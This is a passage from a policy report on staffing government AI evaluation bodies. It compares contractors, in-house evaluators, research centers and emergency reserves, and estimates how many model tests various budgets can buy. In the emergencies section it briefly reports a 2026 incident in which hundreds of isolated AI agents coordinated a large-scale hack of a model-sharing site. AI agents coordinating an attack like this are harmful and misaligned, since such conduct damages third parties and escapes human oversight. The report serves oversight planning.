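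They also asked 11 specialists how much work each kind of test would take within a few years if the risks proved high. Running standard benchmarks would take the least, at one to three people for a week, and looking for dangerous abilities would take the most, at 10 to 100 people for a month. These estimates are a better basis for planning because they start from the work, but they are still opinions. Three of the specialists worked at regulators, which have a reason to want bigger teams, and three worked at AI laboratories.

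### Matching the arrangement to the test

Routine tests, tests for new dangerous abilities, and emergencies need different mixtures of staff.

| | Routine tests | New dangerous abilities | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | In-house staff, with outside help on benchmarks | In-house staff, with experts from universities and nonprofits | In-house staff, in advance |
| **Running** | Contract laboratories, or the developer with surprise reruns | In-house staff, or a research center for classified work | In-house staff and a cleared reserve |
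| **Judging** | In-house staff, with blind rescoring of a sample | In-house staff, with a second team from elsewhere | In-house staff |

#### Routine tests

A routine test uses a settled method and produces results that someone else can check. Examples include a fixed set of hacking exercises and a standard set of attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Contractors can run these tests because the specification leaves them little to decide, as it does for private laboratories that crash-test cars.

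Contractors should have less say over the specification. In 2025 NIST was looking for a contractor to help develop tests of models' ability to do AI research, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought*. That is reasonable if the agency has people who can tell whether the resulting benchmark is any good. Otherwise the contractor effectively decides what the government considers dangerous.

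The main objection to contractors is that few are qualified, and many of those want work from developers. If a public body refused to hire any firm with developers as clients, it might have nobody left to hire. It should instead require contractors to disclose these ties, keep each contractor away from its own clients' models, and rerun a random sample of the tests itself. Some conflict of interest will remain, but it does less harm when a contractor runs a test that someone else can repeat than when it judges an ambiguous result.

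The developer could also run routine tests itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, favours a version of this in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes "confirmatory" assessments that examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions hold up. This costs little and uses the people who know the model best. But Boeing's certification shows how a company can follow the agreed process while the regulator misses a hazard. An evaluation body should accept a developer's results only on tests that the body chose, and only if it can repeat some of them without warning, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

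#### New dangerous abilities

If a new model seems to give unusually good advice on growing a virus, the evaluators need biologists to judge which steps are hard for an amateur, engineers to draw out the model's full ability, and someone to interpret a partial success. No contract can specify all this in advance, so in-house staff should lead every stage of the evaluation.

Critics can fairly reply that governments cannot hire enough of the best people. The UK institute's record partly answers this, but its recruits often stay for a limited time and take with them their knowledge of why earlier tests failed. The body should make at least its senior judges permanent, even if most of its specialists stay for two or three years. These judges need to be able to recognise a bad test and not be looking for a job at an AI company next year, but they don't need to be the world's best model-builders.

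Stein and colleagues suggest an integrated team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior representatives of the AI laboratory. The laboratory's engineers can prevent mistakes, such as a faulty set-up that makes a model look weaker than it is, but as team members they would also influence the verdict. The evaluators could instead put questions to them in writing and keep the answers with the test records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) accepts a reported plan to prioritise experts from leading companies but asks the administration to also include academics and independent research organisations. That mix is better suited to designing tests than to judging the results.

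A federally funded research center could supply scarce skills for longer than a secondment does. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory of this kind. A small version would have dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

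The obvious difficulty is that recent centers took about 18 months to set up, and an AI test can become obsolete in less time. Another problem, which gets less attention in the proposal, is that the laboratory would also support exports of American AI. A center expected to help sell American models has a reason to evaluate them leniently. If Commerce sets up the laboratory, it should leave export promotion to another organization.

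Using existing centers would avoid most of the delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a plan for the classified hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June. At present the NSA helps set the benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models meet them. Under the plan, research centers such as MITRE's would run the tests and report whether a model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The plan's estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

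This would separate the testers from the official who makes the decision and leave a written record of any disagreement. It would do little about political pressure, because the Pentagon sponsors the centers and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. Congress could reduce that weakness by requiring the centers to send it their reports unaltered, as the law already does for the operational test office's reports on major weapons.

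#### Emergencies

In an emergency, evaluators have days to learn what a model can do. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a similar incident, officials would want to know quickly whether other copies could do the same and whether a proposed fix worked.

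Even the faster US hiring methods routinely take three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI. Its main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded centers. The government would clear them in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year, and call them up as special government employees. The report also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts are on retainer and bill only for the hours they work. FEMA, the US disaster agency, similarly signs contracts before disasters.

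Reservists from AI companies would keep their jobs and probably their shares. The institute wants employers to top up their government pay as far as the law allows, and proposes barriers to keep people away from information that would create a conflict of interest. Those barriers would be hard to maintain during a crisis, when a small group has to share everything quickly. The institute notes that a company whose model was involved might gain from joining the response, because that could limit the damage to its reputation. Companies may also refuse to release their best people when the companies need them most.

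The reserve should therefore draw mainly on universities, nonprofits and research centers, and keep company employees off any case that involves their employer or a direct competitor. This would exclude some of the most capable people, which might make the response worse. The developer's engineers would still have to explain their system and help contain it, but they should not decide when it is safe again.

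A reserve also needs a competent permanent team to join. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the US center to include emergency assessment, with special hiring powers and its own secure computing. That makes more sense than a separate crisis agency, because the same people would stay in practice by testing models between emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI considered several places to house the corps and judged that the White House would give it prestige but leave it especially vulnerable to changes in an administration's priorities.

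### What the budgets buy

The US center gets $10 million a year and the UK institute £66 million. The estimate below shows roughly how much testing each could do. Only some of the inputs come from published figures, and the rest are assumptions that a reader can replace:

- A pound is worth $1.34, so the UK budget is about $88 million.
- A quarter of each budget goes on computing and secure facilities, leaving $7.5 million and $66 million for people.
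- An in-house evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including a share of managers, lawyers and other support staff.
- An evaluator at a research center costs $500,000. Adjusted for inflation, the average for defense centers in 1995 would be about $360,000, and AI specialists cost more.
- Testing one model for one kind of risk takes 12 people for a month. Stein and colleagues expected that some tests would need up to a dozen people for a single threat. A contractor charges $600,000 to run such a test.
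- A full evaluation covers four kinds of risk and needs another 12 months of one person's time for judging and management. That makes 60 person-months, or five staff-years.
- Evaluators spend half their time on live tests and the other half on research and new methods. A body therefore needs ten evaluators for each full evaluation it does in a year.

Each row of the table shows what happens if the whole staffing budget goes to one arrangement, except the contractor row, where part of the budget goes to in-house judges.

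| | $10 million | £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluators | 19 | 166 |
| Full evaluations a year | about 2 | about 17 |
| Research center evaluators | 15 | 133 |
| Full evaluations a year | 1 or 2 | about 13 |
| Single-risk tests by contractors, with no judges | 12 | 110 |
| Full evaluations a year, with in-house judges | about 2 | about 21 |

If five developers each release four important models or updates a year, there are 20 to test. The US center could fully evaluate two of them, but it would do better to concentrate on one risk, such as hacking, which it could test in seven or eight models. The UK institute could in theory cover most of the 20, but it also pays for outside research and policy work, which leaves it with slightly more than 100 technical staff, so ten is more realistic.

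The comparison overstates the value of contractors, who appear to be the best value for the larger budget. The contract price covers running an existing test, while in-house evaluators spend half their time developing new ones. If a body spent its whole budget on contractors, it would run more tests this year, but its tests would be worse next year.

Evaluating all 20 models would take about 200 in-house evaluators and cost roughly £80 million a year. This agrees with Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of staff, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses their figure for the size of a test team. The result depends heavily on that figure. With 100 people on each risk, the top of their specialists' range, even the UK institute could afford only two full evaluations a year. Automation reduces the number of staff needed. The institute's red team already uses an algorithm to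 send thousands of prompts to a model, and the specialists' estimates may not reflect this because they date from early 2024.

The work arrives in bursts, a more awkward problem that annual totals don't show. Under the June order, US officials can ask for a model up to 30 days before its release to selected partners. Testing it for four risks in that time would take 48 people at once, not counting the judges. The US center's 19 people could test for only one risk. If half of its 166 notional evaluators were available, the UK institute could do one full evaluation in a month but not two. Contractors and reservists are most useful for covering these peaks, provided the body has already cleared them and shown them its methods.

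The UK's October 2026 budget package included an additional £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would pay for about 100 more evaluators and ten more full evaluations a year on the same assumptions. It is unclear whether the institute could find 100 more good evaluators.

### What different countries need

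A body with enforcement powers, such as the EU AI Office, can demand access, so it has less need to keep developers friendly. But its findings have to survive legal challenges from companies with excellent lawyers, so it needs its own staff to explain in court why a test was sound, and contractors who do not also work for the company being tested. On the budget's assumptions, the 40 or so people in the AI safety unit could do at most four full evaluations a year, even if all of them were evaluators. The closest precedent is the Commission's online platform rules. Stein and colleagues found a hiring campaign for 50 people to enforce them, and estimated that only a fifth of the staff were technical. That share may be enough to check a platform's procedures, but it is far too low for testing models.

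Legal power also does little good if the body cannot finish its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require evaluations by the US center before release. Under the proposal, the center could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity. A company facing an understaffed evaluator could wait for the deadline to pass. The law should let the evaluator pause the deadline when the developer supplies a model late or withholds records, but not when the evaluator is short of staff. Otherwise, a government could delay a company indefinitely by understaffing its own evaluator.

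The UK institute and the US center depend on companies' goodwill for access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Its influence comes from helping companies find flaws, so in-house skill helps it gain access as well as make better judgments. Contracting out its best work would leave it with less to offer. If it published what access it requested and what it received, even where test results are secret, companies would find it harder to withhold access quietly.

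The US center has the agreements it needs to begin. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that will give it access to models before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agreements allow tests in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. Borrowing security-cleared evaluators is a sensible way to stretch $10 million, but it doesn't make the center more independent of politicians. Reuters relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. A law protecting its director and requiring reports to Congress may help more here than ten extra evaluators.

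A small state cannot copy either arrangement. With $3 million a year, it could employ five or six evaluators and test one kind of risk in perhaps two AI models. It would get more for its money by specialising, for example in attacks in its own language or in a subject where its universities are strong. It could also do the blind rescoring that a larger institute cannot easily do alone. Lending staff to that institute for a year or two would build their skills faster than training them at home.

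This plan leaves the small state dependent on its partner for access and for most of its information. Even the UK institute lost access to new American models for a time, and a junior partner would have less influence. The small state should therefore keep some work that needs no one's permission, such as testing open-weight models and models already on sale. These tests come too late to stop a release, but they can show whether a larger institute's reassurance was justified.
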